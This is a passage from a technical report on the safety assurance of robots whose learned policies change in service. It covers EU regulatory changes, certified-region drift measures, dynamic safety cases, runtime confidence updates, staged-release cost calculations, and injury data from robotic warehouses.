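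Some legal commentary still reflects the earlier position. Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026) finished their analysis for *AI Agents Under EU Law* in April, before the amendment. Even *ARC-2*, a later paper on certifying robots, cites the amendment only for its postponed dates and says the underlying obligations remain. For AI that was high-risk only because it was a safety component of machinery, those obligations must now be imposed through the Machinery Regulation.

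The amendment is meant to avoid the wasted effort of applying two sets of rules to one machine. In its recitals, the European Union blames late standards and slow preparation by national authorities for a heavier burden than legislators had expected, and says it wants to avoid overlapping or inconsistent supervision. EUROGIP gives the example of a manufacturer that puts its own AI safety component in a machine. The manufacturer should no longer need one assessment for the component under the AI Act and another for the whole machine. A single procedure makes sense here because safety depends on how the component and the machine work together.

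A trade union at the warehouse could object that the amendment removes protections before anyone has seen the rules that will replace them. Under the original timetable, all of the AI Act's rules would have applied by 2 August 2027, a year before the deadline for the new machinery rules. The Act also requires employers to inform workers and their representatives before using a high-risk AI system in the workplace. The Machinery Regulation mainly covers companies that make and sell machines, so this duty on employers would not obviously fit there. General EU law on health and safety at work still requires employers to consult workers about new technology, but a union might reasonably want to be told specifically that a learned system controls when a robot stops.

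EUROGIP stresses that the legislators meant to reorganise the obligations without removing them, and that the effect will depend on the delegated act. The union's objection will be easier to judge when the Commission publishes a draft. If the draft reproduces the requirements on data, record keeping and human oversight, little will have been lost except time and the duty to inform workers.

### Can a manufacturer foresee a change if it knows only the limits?

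All of these rules depend on the manufacturer having foreseen or determined the changes in advance. With on-board learning, the manufacturer usually knows only the limits within which the robot will change. A critic could say that this isn't foresight, because a manufacturer who knows only that the grip force will end up between 40 and 60 newtons can't predict what any particular robot will do.

The critic asks for too much when only a single setting changes. Engineers routinely approve ranges, such as boxes of up to 15 kilograms, without knowing the weight of the next box. If tests at grip forces of 40, 50 and 60 newtons show that the robot neither drops nor crushes cartons, and the engineers have a physical reason to expect nothing unusual in between, they have foreseen the effects that matter.

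The argument gets weaker as the number of settings grows. To test every combination of highest and lowest values, engineers need 4 tests for two settings, 1,024 for ten, and more than a million for twenty. The worst case may also lie between the extremes. For example, a long box might swing most at a medium speed that matches the arm's natural frequency. A policy has millions of weights or more, and engineers would learn almost nothing about how the robot behaves from a limit on each one.

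The FDA cleared a plan for Maestro that set out in advance the purpose of a change and the test it must pass. Nobody yet knew the retrained model's weights, but the agency knew that the model would learn to recognise cautery hooks and how Moon would test it. This kind of foresight is more useful for a learned policy, provided that the change is tested before it can harm anyone. A fleet update meets that condition, but a robot that uses new weights as soon as it has learned them does not, unless it first tests them automatically.

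Passing the acceptance test must also provide evidence about hazards the test doesn't cover. Retraining on new packaging could unintentionally change how the robot reacts when someone reaches under a raised box. The developer will probably discover this if the test includes that situation. Otherwise, the retraining could lead to injuries the developer didn't foresee, even though the retraining itself was planned. A regulator should therefore ask for a list of the hazards that retraining could create, and reject a plan that only limits the size of the change.

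Nannini and colleagues identify the same boundary, between adaptation a provider anticipated and substantial modification, as a problem for AI agents that carry out tasks with software. They conclude that high-risk agents whose behaviour drifts in ways that can't be traced can't currently meet the AI Act's essential requirements. They mostly discuss office software, and robots in machinery now come under different rules, but the need to trace changes applies to robots too. If the warehouse robots don't log their grip settings, the company can't show that the changes stayed within the limits it foresaw.

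### ARC-2 and the certified region

One proposal treats the limits themselves as the thing to certify. Eide and Holt (2026), in *ARC-2*, define a certified region B, which contains all the states in which assessors have accepted the robot, and measure how far the robot's current state S(t) lies from it:

Δ(t) = the smallest distance between S(t) and any point in B.

The distance is zero inside the certified region. Outside it, the robot may continue while the distance stays within an agreed tolerance. If the distance exceeds that tolerance, the robot must respond in a predetermined way, such as by working in a smaller area or undergoing a new evaluation. Because the distance is always measured from the certified region, it also shows slow drift.

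The paper divides the distance into four kinds of change: in the model, in the robot's measured abilities, in its performance at work, and in its surroundings. If a model keeps learning, Eide and Holt would compare it with a pre-approved "change envelope", which they liken to the FDA's plans. If the surroundings have changed too much, they would recertify the robot or redefine its operating domain, because the old region can no longer be used to judge whether the robot is safe there. This could happen if a warehouse switched from dry cartons to chilled, damp ones.

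Permissions can shrink automatically when a measurement crosses its threshold, but only people can expand them. This is a sound rule for a robot that appears to have improved, because if its drop rate falls by half, it may have learned a better grip or it may be getting easier boxes. Eide and Holt would also add each confirmed failure to the tests for the next certification, so that a robot couldn't regain approval by doing well on unrelated tasks.

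They call the approach "delta management". A confirmed drop in one measured ability triggers a new evaluation, but the paper gives no method for deciding which old results remain valid. Assessors therefore have no basis for retesting only what has changed, although the name might suggest they could. The warehouse company could use the framework to decide when to reassess, and perhaps where to look first, but the framework wouldn't shorten the reassessment.

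European machinery practice offers a limited precedent for partial assessment. Type-examination certificates issued under the old directive stay valid until they expire. If a certified machine also has to meet new requirements on AI or cybersecurity, a notified body can issue a supplementary certificate covering only those requirements, according to the European Commission's minutes. The old results still describe the machine because only the law has changed. After an update to a robot's policy, someone would have to show that the old results still describe the robot before relying on a partial assessment.

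The distance from the certified region is also hard to define. Suppose the region covers grips of 40 to 60 newtons and speeds up to 1.5 metres a second, and engineers divide each deviation by the width of its range. A robot gripping at 66 newtons is then 0.3 outside the region, and one driving at 1.6 metres a second is about 0.07 outside. With a tolerance of 0.1, only the first robot triggers a response, although the second needs about 7 centimetres more to stop for a person than it would at 1.5 metres a second. Eide and Holt acknowledge that they haven't fully specified the measure, and they keep hard limits, such as a limit on force, separate from it. The company would also need a separate hard limit on speed.

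Eide and Holt work for Wybe Labs, which develops governance tools for autonomous systems. They say they have not tested the framework on real or simulated robots, and they have no validated thresholds and no figures for false alarms or missed failures. The warehouse company could test the idea cheaply by applying it to its logs from versions 1 to 7 and checking whether the distance rose before known incidents.

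## Monitoring the robot and revising its safety case

A change plan sets out which updates the warehouse company may make, but only measurements taken while the robot is in service can show whether the claims behind the plan remain true. A claim could become false if someone polishes a floor or moves a shelf, or if version 8 turns out to drive closer to people than version 7 did. The company needs to notice such changes before anyone gets hurt, and then decide what it can still claim in its safety case.

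### Dynamic safety cases

A dynamic safety case links its claims to measurements of the system in operation, so that people can revise a claim, or their confidence in it, as data arrive. Denney, Pai and Habli described the idea in *Dynamic Safety Cases for Through-Life Safety Assurance* (2015), using an example from aviation. Good practice already required owners to keep a safety case up to date, and the paper added a planned connection between particular measurements and particular parts of the argument. In NASA's *New Tool for Developing Safety Assurance Cases* (2020), Denney explained the motive, which was that a safety case should be an "active document" that governs what people do and changes as they learn more about the hazards.

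The method is meant to catch what Denney and Pai (2024), in *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance*, call practical drift. Staff relax one safeguard slightly to get more work done, nothing bad happens, and they relax another. The system then runs at a higher risk than anyone approved, although it still has no incidents on record.

Denney and Pai's worked example is an aircraft that taxis by itself, using a neural network to estimate its position from camera images. A backup function should disengage the network when its estimates are wrong, and did so in 24 of 32 flight tests. To clear the runway faster, the operators let the network run longer before disengaging it. The backup then fails the original requirement in 4 of 10 taxi runs. The estimated probability of leaving the side of the runway rises from 1.6 to 2.4 in 100,000, which is still in the same risk category. If the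 operators also delay emergency braking, it rises to 24 in 100,000, 15 times the original figure. These numbers are invented, but they show how two changes that look reasonable can together raise the risk before any aircraft has left the runway.

In *Towards Dynamic Safety Cases for Cobots*, Buysse, Tloul and colleagues (2025) apply the idea to collaborative robots, which share space with people, and report that practical applications are still rare.

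### Two things to monitor

One monitor checks whether the robot can still stop before it reaches a person, and overrides the robot's actions within a fraction of a second if it can't. A dynamic safety case also needs monitors that check whether the assumptions behind each of its claims still hold. Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues propose a separate monitor for each assumption made at design time, which calculates how confident engineers can be that the assumption is still true. This kind of monitoring can be slower. In *Dynamic Assurance Cases*, Denney, Menzies and Pai (2023) distinguish updates during a mission from updates between missions.

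A robot can pass the first kind of check while its safety case fails the second. Suppose the protective stop fails once in 100,000 uses and version 7 triggers it 80 times a day across the fleet. The company can expect one failed stop about every three and a half years. If version 8 drives toward people more aggressively and triggers the stop 800 times a day, that becomes one about every four months. Almost every stop still works, so the robot's own monitor detects nothing wrong. But the safety case depended on the policy rarely needing the stop, which is no longer true.

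### Following one indicator

A safety performance indicator is a measured quantity with a threshold, tied to a claim in the safety case. Denney and Pai add an exposure, which is the amount of operation over which to measure the quantity. Some indicators are lagging, such as the number of injuries, and others are leading, such as the number of times a robot comes too close to someone.

Distance alone would be a poor leading indicator. A robot 0.8 metres from a person standing still has plenty of room at 0.3 metres a second, but only 12.5 centimetres to spare at 1.5 metres a second. The warehouse company therefore records the smallest spare distance in each encounter, using the same formula as the control barrier function.

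| Step | What the company sets or does |
|---|---|
| Claim | The learned policy leaves at least 0.2 metres of spare distance in 999 of every 1,000 encounters with people. |
| Sensor | Each robot logs its speed and its scanner's distance readings 20 times a second. |
| Threshold | No more than 110 close approaches (below 0.2 metres) in 80,000 encounters, which is about one day's work for the fleet. |
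| Alarm | The fleet's safety manager receives the count, broken down by warehouse and policy version, at the end of each day. |
| Decision | The manager can lower the speed limit, restore the previous policy or halt the robots. |
| Revised claim | The authors of the safety case rewrite the claim to match what the evidence now supports. |

The choice of sensor affects the threshold. If a robot and a walking person approach each other at a combined 3.1 metres a second, the gap shrinks by about 15 centimetres between readings, so a margin much smaller than 0.2 metres would be unreliable. The alarm level must also allow for random variation. A fleet that just meets the claim averages 80 close approaches a day. If encounters are independent, that fleet would exceed an alarm level of 110 about once in four or five years, whereas a fleet whose rate had doubled would almost certainly exceed it on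 the first day.

Suppose the count reaches 150 on the third day of version 8. About half of the close approaches come from one of the company's ten warehouses, where new shelves hide people who step out of a side aisle. The shelves went up in the same week as the update, so the manager can't yet tell which caused the close approaches there. The manager limits every robot in that warehouse to 1 metre a second, then puts version 7 back on half of them for a week. Robots running either version come equally close to people at the hidden junction, and they come that close nowhere else in the warehouse, which suggests that the shelves are the cause.

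The revised safety case limits the original claim to junctions with a clear view and adds a claim for hidden junctions under the lower speed limit. The old test results don't support the added claim, so it starts with only that week's evidence.

The manager should also look for harm that the indicator can't account for. Denney, Menzies and Pai consider a design incomplete if the risk of an accident increases while its known causes and safeguards stay as expected. For example, if injuries went up while close approaches stayed at 80 a day, the safety case would be missing a hazard. Their rules also require operation to stop if the estimated risk exceeds the agreed target.

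### Belief, disbelief and uncertainty

The manager's decision changed the wording of a claim. Other researchers want software to update the confidence in each claim automatically. Herd, Heinemann and colleagues (2026), in *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments*, do this with subjective logic, a form of reasoning that keeps a lack of evidence separate from evidence against a claim. After r observations that support a claim and s that oppose it,

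belief b = r/(r + s + 2)

disbelief d = s/(r + s + 2)

uncertainty u = 2/(r + s + 2).

The three always add up to 1. With no observations, uncertainty is 1, and it shrinks as observations of either kind accumulate. The 2 in each formula sets how fast it shrinks. If that number were larger, it would take more observations to reduce uncertainty by the same amount. To turn an opinion into a single estimated probability, the method normally adds half of the uncertainty to the belief.

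Suppose a robot works through 98 periods without breaching an indicator. Belief is 98/100, or 0.98, disbelief is 0, and uncertainty is 0.02. If the robot then breaches the indicator once, simple counting lowers belief only to 98/101, or about 0.97. Herd, Heinemann and colleagues consider this too slow for a safety signal, because a breach may mean that the claim is false, while each clean period is only weak evidence that it is true.

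Their rule therefore has two steps:

1. It adds the new observations to the old ones, as simple counting does.
2. It moves some of the belief to disbelief, in proportion to the evidence of a violation in the newest data, and leaves uncertainty unchanged.

The second step uses an operator from an earlier paper by Herd, Kelly and colleagues, and the newer paper describes it in words. If the share of belief that moves equals the disbelief calculated from the newest data alone, a single period with a violation moves 1/(0 + 1 + 2), or a third, of the belief.

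| After | Belief | Disbelief | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 98 clean periods | 0.980 | 0 | 0.020 |
| One violation, by simple counting | 0.970 | 0.010 | 0.020 |
| One violation, with the penalty | 0.647 | 0.333 | 0.020 |

On this reading, the robot would need about 1,100 clean periods to bring belief back to 0.97. The penalty also depends on how the engineers group the data. If the violation arrived in a batch with nine clean periods, the batch's disbelief would be 1/12, and belief would fall only to about 0.89. Herd, Heinemann and colleagues acknowledge that the rule departs from standard probability. A belief of 0.647 is therefore better read as the level of an alarm than as a 65% chance that the claim is true.

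### The construction-cone experiment

Herd, Heinemann and colleagues tried the rule on a simulated car that had to recognise roadworks. Its learned detector had found 2,334 traffic cones in tests and missed 106, a success rate of 95.66%. This gave a belief of 0.956 and an uncertainty of only 0.0008. They then increased the uncertainty because they could not be sure of the test data's quality. While the car drove, a monitor checked each camera frame and recorded a violation if the detector missed at least half of the cones within a set distance. The monitor updated the claim after every ten frames.

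In one scene, the detector misjudged several cones, probably because some stood in front of others. Belief in the claim fell at once and recovered slowly, as intended. Over a stretch without violations, belief rose and uncertainty shrank. A shorter drive at night left more uncertainty because it produced less data.

These results show that the rule behaves as designed, but the monitor applied a much weaker standard than the claim. A detector that missed four cones out of ten in every frame would never trigger a violation, so belief in a claim based on 95.66% success would keep rising. The monitor also counted frames with no cones as successes. A warehouse company that counted empty frames the same way would gain confidence every time a robot drove down an empty aisle, which is why the close-approach indicator counts encounters rather than hours.

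The simulator also gave the monitor the true position of every cone. A deployed robot's monitor would not have this information and would need another source for it, such as cameras above the aisles or people who check a sample of recordings.

### CUBICS and performance by situation

CUBICS, Herd and colleagues' method for keeping separate evidence for each situation, uses the same three quantities. The software estimates how likely the machine is to be in each situation and divides each new observation among the situations in proportion. If it estimates an 80% probability that it is raining and the detector misses someone, it adds 0.8 of a failure to the record for rain and 0.2 to the record for dry weather. It can then combine the records into one overall estimate, weighted by how often each situation occurs.

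Herd and colleagues first simulated 5,000 operating cycles in eight situations with known failure rates. The estimates converged on the true rates but remained less certain for the rare situations. This was an easy test, because the software always knew which situation it was in. They then applied the method to a detector's results on 10,000 road images. The results for people were as follows.

| Conditions | People found | People missed | Estimated success rate | Uncertainty |
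|---|---|---|---|---|
| All images together | 16,101 | 8,549 | 65.3% | 0.0001 |
| Clear, daytime | 2,758 | 1,484 | 65.0% | 0.0005 |
| Rain, night | 218 | 157 | 58.1% | 0.005 |
| Fog, dawn or dusk | 5 | 17 | 25.0% | 0.083 |

The first row alone doesn't show how badly the detector performed in fog. Even 22 people are enough to show that something is wrong. If the detections were independent, a detector with a true success rate of 65% would do this badly in fewer than one in 10,000 such tests. They may not be independent, since several of the people could appear in one image, but the result is a good reason to keep the machine out of fog until someone has tested it there.

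The separate records are reliable only if results are sorted correctly. When Herd and colleagues deliberately moved results from clear days into the record for fog, even small amounts made the estimate for fog noticeably more favorable. A warehouse robot that can't tell damp cartons from dry ones would similarly count easy lifts of dry cartons in its record for damp ones.

CUBICS has a more serious limitation for robots that change, because it never discounts old evidence. Suppose version 7 had 100 close approaches in 100,000 encounters and version 8 triples the rate. After version 8 has had 10,000 encounters and 30 close approaches, the combined estimate is about 1.2 in 1,000, while version 8's true rate is 3 in 1,000. Herd and colleagues acknowledge that drift could make their estimates overconfident. The company should start a new record with each version and use old evidence only to the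 extent that it can justify the claim that the new version is no worse.

### Which near misses predict injuries

Injuries are too rare to give a useful warning in time, so the warning has to come from more frequent events. Suppose that the fleet injures one person per million hours and that version 8 triples that rate. The company would expect 0.67 injuries in the version's four weeks of service, so there is about an even chance that the developer will replace version 8 before it has injured anyone.

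The best evidence that near misses predict injuries comes from road traffic. Junctions with more conflicts, in which two road users narrowly avoid each other, tend to have more crashes of the same type. Minor mishaps in general are a much weaker guide to severe injuries, because the two often have different causes. If warehouse robots start dropping half as many boxes, for example, their operator has learned almost nothing about the risk that a robot will crush someone against a shelf.

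Work on dynamic safety cases doesn't yet fill this gap for robots. Denney and Pai's figures are illustrative, and Herd, Heinemann and colleagues counted missed cones rather than collisions. A moving robot can't hit someone without first coming close, so close approaches are a plausible indicator, but this doesn't establish how many of them correspond to one injury.

Adaptation can change that ratio. Suppose version 8 halves the number of close approaches but has learned to carry boxes higher, so a hard stop is four times as likely to throw one onto somebody. The indicator would improve even though injuries from thrown boxes doubled. After each update, the company therefore has to check what happens during close approaches as well as how many there are.

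A near miss can also reveal a fault without helping to predict a rate. When Waymo's robotaxis drove past stopped school buses, it was clear that the software had a fault, even without a statistical link to injuries. Similarly, if a warehouse robot fails once to slow for a person kneeling in an aisle, engineers should investigate even if the monthly near-miss count is normal.

### Faults that the monitor shares with the robot

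The close-approach indicator relies on the scanner that also triggers the protective stop. If the scanner fails to detect a worker in dark clothing, the robot doesn't slow down and the log contains no encounter. The most dangerous approaches would then be missing from the data, and the indicator could improve as the scanner got worse. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* lists less visible things that supposedly redundant parts may share, including software, communication links, calibration and power.

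Burton and McDermid (2023) argue in *Closing the gaps* that the remedy for hazards nobody has thought of has to come from outside the system, because a system can't measure its own complete ignorance. In the warehouse, outside checks could include overhead cameras and reports from staff. If the cameras record 50 close approaches in a sample week and the robots' logs contain only 40 of them, the logs are missing about a fifth, and the company should correct its counts and find out why the logs are incomplete. Staff reports are harder to count but can describe things that no indicator measures, such as a robot that startles people.

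### Thresholds and alarms

A manager under pressure to keep the fleet running can choose a threshold that the robots meet after seeing the data. After a bad week, for example, the company might lower the threshold for a close approach from 0.2 metres of spare distance to 0.1, because 0.2 "produced too many false alarms". To prevent this, Denney and Pai's example requires operators to keep counting failures by the original definition even after they relax the backup function. Otherwise, relaxing the function would increase the risk and also remove the evidence of the increase.

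Thresholds sometimes need to change, and Herd, Heinemann and colleagues expect theirs to require extensive tuning. The company can allow for this by fixing each threshold before releasing an update and reanalyzing old data whenever it adopts a new threshold. *Defeater Cards* (2026), which proposes a standard record for each doubt about a safety case, asks for a written justification whenever someone dismisses a doubt. Managers should also justify in writing any decision to overrule an alarm.

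Too many alarms are also a hazard, because people stop reading them. If each of the 500 robots had 20 indicators, and each indicator had a 1% chance of a false alarm per day, the safety manager would receive an average of 100 false alarms a day. Denney and Pai's illustrative threshold would also raise too many false alarms. It allows up to two failures of the backup function in ten taxi runs, although the backup failed a quarter of its flight tests. An aircraft whose backup worked as well as it did in those tests would breach the threshold in 47% of ten-run samples.

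Herd, Heinemann and colleagues suggest acting only when a drop in confidence lasts for a set time or number of observations. This reduces false alarms but delays the response to real problems. If the warehouse company waited for three bad days in a row, people would have 240,000 encounters with the robots before anyone acted. The company would do better to act after one bad day on indicators about people, and to wait only on indicators about damaged boxes.

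### When every robot is different

As with dropped boxes, a change on a single robot takes much longer to detect than a change across the fleet. One robot has about 160 encounters a day, so at the permitted rate it has 4 or 5 close approaches in four weeks. To keep false alarms to roughly one per four weeks across the fleet, the company would have to set each robot's alarm at 12 close approaches. If a robot's own tuning tripled its rate, there would be a 31% chance of no alarm during the four weeks.

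The company can do better by monitoring what the robot has learned. Speed and grip settings are available immediately, and a robot whose settings have moved outside the tested range needs attention even if it hasn't come close to anyone. The company can also pool the counts from robots with similar settings. If 50 robots have all learned to corner faster, together they produce 8,000 encounters a day, and a tripled rate would show up within days. This works for a handful of settings, but there would be no obvious way to group robots that changed their policy's weights independently.

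### The objection about false precision

Critics argue that automatic updates put a precise number on something nobody can measure precisely. *Defeater Cards* warns that people can manipulate confidence figures to create an illusion of rigour. When a display shows that belief in a safety claim has risen from 0.956 to 0.961, those figures depend partly on choices about thresholds, batch sizes and the number 2 in the formulas.

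Herd and colleagues reply that their method shows uncertainty that a single figure would hide. In the tests on road images, the combined estimate for people was 65.3% whether or not they separated the situations, but separating them gave 21 times as much uncertainty. The data contained only one truck in fog at night, and the detector missed it. A simple success rate would be 0%, but CUBICS gives an estimate of 33% with an uncertainty of 0.67, which shows a clear need for more data. Herd, Heinemann and colleagues add that their calculations let an auditor trace each violation to its effect on a claim.

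This is a good answer when data are scarce. It is much weaker when data are plentiful but misleading, because uncertainty shrinks with every observation, informative or not. At ten frames a second, a car that waits beside the same three cones for a minute collects 600 frames, and uncertainty falls to 0.003. Herd, Heinemann and colleagues assume that successive batches of frames are independent, and plan to relax this assumption in future work. The uncertainty figure also excludes the possibility that the engineers chose the wrong indicator or left out a situation.

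To address doubts about probability estimates for rare events, Denney and Pai compare the estimated risk of an accident before and after a change. If both estimates are wrong by the same factor, their ratio is still right. But the ratio can also rest on very little data. In their taxiing example, a backup that still worked 75% of the time would have about a 22% chance of failing at least four times in ten runs, so the estimated rise in risk after the first change could be due to chance.

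Denney, Menzies and Pai write on one of their slides that "the goal is insight, not numbers." The warehouse company can apply this by slowing the robots automatically when the confidence score falls, since a mistaken slowdown mostly wastes time. A rising score should only prompt people to review the evidence and decide whether the robots may go faster.

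## Whether learned behaviour adds risk faster than value

The warehouse company replaces its policy every four weeks because it expects each version to do more useful work than the last, but each version can also introduce a new fault. Operational risk is the expected harm and loss from running a system, including injuries, stoppages, recalls and loss of permission to operate. If learned behaviour increases that risk faster than it increases the value of the work, the company would do better to keep the old policy.

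### The argument about shared faults and fast updates

The case against rapid updates has three premises:

- A better policy earns its value gradually, one task at a time.
- A fault in a shared policy can reach every robot in the fleet at once.
- Developers can release updates faster than operators can test them, train staff to work with them and supervise the results.

It concludes that, if nobody governs the updates, expected losses can grow faster than benefits.

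In *Why governance is the new infrastructure for physical AI*, published by the World Economic Forum in February 2026, Ariki Ono writes that as companies update and distribute robot skills ever faster, "operational risk can scale faster than organizational structures adapt". The views are Ono's own. He compares risk with the speed at which organisations change, and doesn't claim that it grows faster than value. Sonal Madhok, an analyst at the Willis Research Network, describes the insurance industry's concern that one software update or cloud outage could affect thousands of robots, possibly at many companies that use the same supplier. Madhok calls such scenarios speculative.

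These premises don't yet establish the conclusion. If each of the 500 robots had its own policy with a 5% chance of a fault, 25 robots would be faulty on average. If all 500 shared one policy with the same chance of a fault, either all of them or none would be faulty, but the average would still be 25. Sharing a policy therefore makes losses rarer and larger without changing their expected total. That matters to an insurer, or to a company that one very bad month could bankrupt. But the expected total rises only if failures that happen together cost more than the same failures spread over time, or if faster updates make faults more common or harder to catch.

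Failures sometimes have worse consequences when they happen together. On 31 March 2026, more than 100 of Baidu's robotaxis stopped in traffic in the Chinese city of Wuhan, according to police statements in the Los Angeles Times' *Passengers stranded in moving traffic after robotaxi outage in China's Wuhan* (2026). Some passengers were afraid to get out because their car had stopped in the middle lane of an elevated ring road. A hundred separate breakdowns over a year would probably have attracted little attention. After the Wuhan outage, Baidu suspended its service in the city, and it was still suspended 100 days later, according to *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), a commentary on the Chinese news site ifeng.

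Learned behaviour apparently didn't cause the Wuhan stoppage, though. According to the commentary, the cars lost contact with Baidu's cloud system and followed a rule to stop where they were. Cars without learned software would have done the same under that rule, so the stoppage is evidence about shared systems in general.

Fast updates can also leave too little time to notice a fault. In 2025 Waymo reported a recall to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American road safety regulator, because its software could drive vehicles past stopped school buses. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* covers software from the 20 August release until the 5 November release. Its chronology begins with an event on 22 September, 33 days after the first affected release. If a fault in the warehouse took that long to appear, the company would already have replaced the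 version that introduced it, and the next version might have inherited it.

However, a shared fault doesn't make every machine fail. In June 2026 Waymo recalled 3,871 robotaxis because their software might let them enter closed freeway construction zones and keep driving at speed, according to NHTSA (2026). Few of the cars had met the conditions that exposed this fault. The Washington Times (2026) reports six such events around Phoenix in April and seven cars near San Francisco in May.

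Corrections spread through a fleet as easily as faults do. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* describes how an empty Waymo car came to a flooded road it could not cross on 20 April 2026. By the end of that day, according to NHTSA, every affected vehicle had received new maps and tighter weather restrictions. A company with 500 separately programmed robots could hardly have corrected them all so quickly.

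### One update for 500 robots

An invented example shows how an update can lose money on average. Suppose that version 8 saves the warehouse company $1 for every hour that a robot works. The fleet works 224,000 hours in four weeks, so the gain is $224,000. Suppose also that version 8 has a 5% chance of containing a fault that causes one harmful event, costing $500,000, in every 20,000 hours. A faulty version would cause 11.2 events in four weeks, so the expected loss is

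0.05 × 11.2 × $500,000 = $280,000.

If the company installs version 8 on every robot and leaves it there, it loses $56,000 on average. It would struggle to learn this from experience, because 19 updates in 20 would bring in the full $224,000.

Now suppose the company first runs version 8 on 25 robots for a week, which takes 2,800 robot-hours. A faulty version would cause 0.14 harmful events on average, so probably none. If it causes 100 near misses for every harmful event, the trial would produce about 14 near misses, and the chance of seeing no near misses is less than one in a million. The company restores version 7 if the trial reveals a fault. Otherwise it installs version 8 everywhere for the remaining three weeks.

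A good version then brings in $170,800, and a faulty one brings in $2,800 but costs $70,000 on average. The expected gain is

0.95 × $170,800 + 0.05 × ($2,800 − $70,000) ≈ $159,000.

### Assumptions that reverse the result

If the probability of a fault is below 4%, the company would gain on average even if it installed version 8 on every robot and never rolled it back. Below about 1%, the trial would cost more than it saved, because delaying the update on 475 robots for a week forgoes $53,200.

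A less realistic assumption is that, without a trial, the company would leave a faulty version running for four weeks while it caused 11 harmful events. On average, the first event would come after about two and a half days, and most companies would then restore version 7. The table compares four ways of releasing the update.

| Release | Expected net gain | Expected harmful events |
|---|---|---|
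| All 500 robots, with no rollback | −$56,000 | 0.56 |
| All 500 robots, with rollback after the first harmful event | $189,000 | 0.05 |
| 25 robots for a week, then all 500 if the trial reveals no fault | $159,000 | 0.007 |
| 25 robots for two days, then all 500, with rollback after the first harmful event | $197,000 | 0.003 |

Most of the financial improvement comes from rollback. The one-week trial earns about $30,000 less than releasing the update to everyone and rolling back after the first harmful event, but it prevents 86% of the harm. The two-day trial earns more and prevents more harm. A faulty version would produce about four near misses in two days and would go unnoticed only 2% of the time.

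Managers will roll back after the first event only if they recognise that version 8 caused it. If they blame the injured worker and roll back only after a third event, the immediate release earns $141,000, less than the one-week trial earns.

A weakness of the short trial is that it relies on staff telling the fault's near misses from ordinary ones. The company's safety case already allows one close approach per 100 robot-hours, so the 25 trial robots could have 28 in a week without any fault. A faulty version would add 14. If the company rejected any version with 38 or more in that week, it would catch the faulty one about three times in four and reject about 4% of good ones. A two-day trial would show very little. The ratio of 100 near misses to one harmful event is also a guess. If the fault caused no near misses, the one-week trial would fail to detect it 87% of the time.

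A small trial also can't reveal faults that depend on how many robots run the new version. If version 8 prefers a particular shortcut, 25 robots may use it without trouble, but 500 may block it. The company could therefore add a stage that runs version 8 on every robot in one of its ten warehouses. Even such a stage wouldn't have exposed the weakness in Wuhan unless someone had deliberately disconnected the vehicles from the cloud.

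Staged release helps little with changes that each robot makes to itself, because there is no release to hold back. Suppose 5% of the robots, or 25, tune themselves into the same dangerous state. The expected loss is again $280,000. These robots would add two near misses a day to a fleet that may already have 80 a day. That increase would be hard to notice, so the company has to rely on its fixed limits and its checks of each robot's settings.

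### Why a company can't simply pay for injuries

The calculation counts a harmful event as a $500,000 expense. A company can decide for itself whether to risk a broken conveyor, but if a worker's hand is crushed, the worker suffers the harm while the company keeps the gain. No amount of extra output compensates that worker, and safety law doesn't let an employer give the gain and the injury equal weight.

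British law shows how cost can matter without being decisive. Employers must protect their workers "so far as is reasonably practicable". Since a 1949 case about a death in a coal mine, courts have taken this to mean that an employer must adopt a precaution unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk.

Suppose that every harmful event is an injury, and that the company is choosing between the one-week trial and immediate release with rollback after the first injury. The trial gives up $51,400 of output on average and prevents 0.043 injuries, or about $1.2 million per injury prevented. That is 2.4 times the $500,000 per injury in the company's own calculation, so the trial would fail an ordinary cost-benefit test. But an employer would struggle to convince a court that a factor of 2.4 is grossly disproportionate, particularly if a shorter trial would have cost less.

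Ando proposes a similar rule for judging whether a robot is ready for use. The robot would have to meet a minimum standard for each of safety, security, governance, readiness for updates and awareness of the site's limits, and skill at the task could not make up for failing one. A robot that scored 100 for competence and 20 for safety might pass on its average of 60, but it would fail if the minimum for safety were 70. The proposal is not law, and Ando leaves each field to set its own thresholds.

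A release doesn't need zero risk to pass a gate, and the limit in the warehouse safety case is one injury per million robot-hours. The sum is therefore useful only for choosing among releases that already satisfy the safety case.

### Injuries in Amazon's robotic warehouses

Burtch, Greenwood and Ravindran (2023), in *Lucy and the Chocolate Factory*, studied injuries at Amazon warehouses with and without robots. According to Such Science's *Warehouse Robots Cut Serious Injuries but Drive up Minor Ones, Study Finds*, their data covered more than 140 sites in the United States from 2016 to 2020. Robotics was associated with a 40% decrease in severe injuries and a 77% increase in non-severe ones. George Mason University's *Warehouse automation hasn't made workers safer* (2025) describes severe injuries as those that made people miss work, such as broken bones, and non-severe injuries as those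 that often led to lighter duties but no missed days, such as sprains and repetitive strain.

Whether this is an improvement depends on the mix of injuries and how much weight each kind gets. The total number of injuries rises unless at least 66% of the original injuries were severe. If a warehouse started with equal numbers of severe and non-severe injuries, total harm falls only if a non-severe injury counts for less than about half as much as a severe one.

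These definitions also help explain why other accounts disagree. An investigation by the newsroom Reveal, reproduced by the AI Incident Database, found higher injury rates at Amazon's robotic sites in each of four years. But Reveal counted an injury as serious if it led to days off or job restrictions, which combines much of what Burtch and colleagues separated. For a later year, 2022, Amazon's own figures show lower rates of both recordable and lost-time incidents at its robotic sites.

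The robots in these warehouses probably did not adapt after deployment. Fortune (2019) described wheeled machines that carried shelves behind a chain-link fence. A worker who went in wore a belt that signalled the nearest robots to stop. Nothing in these accounts suggests that the machines learned in service, so the study can't show how learned behaviour affects injury rates.

It does show how a machine can increase risk without touching anyone. Robots took over heavy lifting and long walks, but the remaining workers did more repetitive work at a faster pace. Some workers reported targets two to three times as high as at traditional sites, and Burtch and colleagues attribute at least part of the rise in non-severe injuries to this pace. If version 8 delivers boxes 20% faster and managers raise the packers' targets to match, sprains may increase even if the robots stay within every limit on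 speed, force and distance. The company would have to include workers' pace in its safety case and count strains among the results of an update.

### TruDi before and after AI

Reuters investigated the TruDi Navigation System, which surgeons use to see where their instruments are during sinus operations. In 2021 its seller, Acclarent, announced that it had added machine learning to the device, which was already on sale. The software identifies parts of the patient's anatomy and calculates a path between two points that the surgeon chooses.

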